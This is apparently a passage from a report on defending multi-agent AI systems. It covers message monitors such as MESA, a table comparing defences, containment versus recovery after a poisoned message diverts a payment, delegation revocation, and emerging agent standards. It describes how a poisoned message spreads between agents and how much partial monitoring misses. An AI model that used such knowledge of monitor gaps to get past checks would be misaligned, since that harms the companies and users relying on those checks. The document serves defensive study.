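A monitor that watches the whole group can detect patterns that no single agent can, such as the same odd claim arriving from several sources. G-Safeguard and similar systems look for harmful agents using signals such as who communicates with whom and what they send, but many of them act only after suspicious behaviour has appeared. SAIGuard, a more recent design described by Yang and colleagues, predicts how a message would change the receiving agent's state and can block the message before delivery.

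Checking every message takes time and money and raises more false alarms, so Li and colleagues built MESA to rank channels by how much damage a corrupted message could do there. It combines eight measurements, six of which describe the channel's place in the network, such as whether information could reach the recipient by another route. The other two measure how much accuracy falls in trial runs without an attack when the channel is missing or carries only filler. The operator doesn't need examples of attacks.

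In a customer-service system, the top 10% of channels in the ranking accounted for 33.9% of successful attacks, compared with 15.5% for channels chosen at random. Li and colleagues added a detector to one-fifth of the channels. It prevented 32.2% of attacks when they used the ranking to choose those channels and 14.0% when they didn't. The advantage also held against attackers who could estimate which channels mattered or where the defences were.

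Even with the better figure, about two-thirds of the attacks got through. MESA helps a company use a limited budget well, but doesn't make partial monitoring sufficient. The ranking also measures only potential damage, not how easily an attacker can reach a channel. In the headset purchase, the channel from the sourcing agent to the payment agent deserves attention for both reasons, because its messages determine where the money goes and its sender reads the open web.

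### Five questions for comparing defences

Yang and colleagues suggest comparing defences by asking which attack path each one blocks, what it can observe, what it can change, what has to be trustworthy for it to work, and what it can recover. Applied to the main defences here, the questions give these answers:

| Defence | Path blocked | What it observes | What it can change | What must be trustworthy | What it can recover |
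|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed messages | Forged, altered or repeated messages | Each message and signature | Reject the message | The sender's key and the sender itself | Nothing, but they show who sent what |
| Task-limited tokens | Actions beyond the permission granted | Each request to a service | Refuse the request | The token issuer and the service | Permission that nobody has used yet |
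| Provenance labels | Untrusted data reaching a sensitive action | The sources of each value | Block the action or ask a person | The software that attaches and carries labels | Nothing directly, but they help find affected data |
| Message monitor | Attacks that produce suspicious messages | The channels it covers | Block messages or isolate an agent | The monitor and its logs | Nothing directly, but it can show where an attack spread |

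Blocking one path may leave another open. If the payment agent rejects the account number because of its label, the attacker could try to get the same number into the supplier records, which the payment agent trusts. Yang and colleagues therefore argue that a defence that interrupts one step doesn't show that the whole system is safe.

Delegation can also concentrate trust in one place. Patil's delegation service enforces every rule in the chain, so an attacker who took it over could remove all the protections at once. Patil suggests requiring signatures from two of three copies of the service. In simulations, this setup kept working when one copy failed or produced false signatures, and issued no tokens when two failed.

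### Why containment is not recovery

Suppose the company had no provenance labels and the $1,900 went to the attacker. When someone notices, the company shuts down the sourcing agent and cancels its token. This contains the attack by stopping the agent from sending more false orders. But the money is gone, and the purchasing assistant may have saved the attacker's account in its memory as a reliable supplier's. If so, when it orders more headsets next month, it pays the same account, this time relying on its own notes.

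To recover, the company has to find everything that came from the false message, cancel any permissions that other agents inherited, correct the stored records and then check that payments go to the right place again. It may also have to ask the bank to return the money, because changing the agents can't recover it.

Delegation records work best for cancelling inherited permissions. Patil's service can revoke a token and every token that descends from it. Revocation takes effect faster for riskier tools. An agent needs fresh approval for each high-risk action, so revocation blocks those actions at once. The agent may keep using medium-risk tools until its next scheduled check, and an audit finds any continued use of low-risk tools only afterwards.

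Revoking an agent's authority can also disrupt other legitimate tasks that depend on it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes VERA, a system that cancels individual links in the delegation network, so a shared agent remains available as long as at least one independent chain of authorisation is still valid.

These measures do not repair the assistant's memory. A delegation record shows who gave whom permission, but the account number may have spread through notes and summaries that no one needed permission to write.

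### Which standards exist, and who uses them?

A2A 1.0, which its developers froze on March 12, 2026, is the most established standard for communication between agents. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* presents signed cards as a feature of the new version. In April, Microsoft (2026) also highlighted them when announcing support for version 1.0 in its tools for building agents. However, signing the cards and checking the signatures are both optional, so companies that support the protocol may not use the signatures.

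Old and new versions are likely to run side by side for some time. Ghumare reports that the project maintains software kits for six programming languages, which don't all get new features at the same time. The JavaScript kit reached version 1.0 on July 22, four months after the specification. The new kits can still communicate with agents that use version 0.3, and a request without a version number is treated as 0.3.

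Standards for delegation are at a much earlier stage. *AIP* (2026) notes that MCP and A2A define how agents communicate but not who they are. It lists four drafts submitted in early 2026 to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, and finds that each covers only part of the problem. One of the four is Agentic JWT, whose latest version, Goswami's *Secure Intent Protocol* (2026), is dated June 27 and expires on December 29. It is a working document intended to be informational, so it wouldn't become a binding standard even if the IETF published it. Goswami has also applied for a patent on the design, which could affect how widely other companies adopt it.

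Payment companies are developing their own rules. Besides Google's AP2, *Provable Authority* mentions a protocol from OpenAI and Stripe for checkout by agents and one from Visa that lets merchants verify an agent's identity. A shop that wants to sell to every kind of agent may have to support several of these protocols.

Public bodies have only begun this work. NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on February 17, 2026, and was still collecting public comments in April, according to Patil. Companies can already use established standards for authentication and integrity, but they mostly have to design their own checks for semantic validation, which OWASP's ASI07 entry also mentions.
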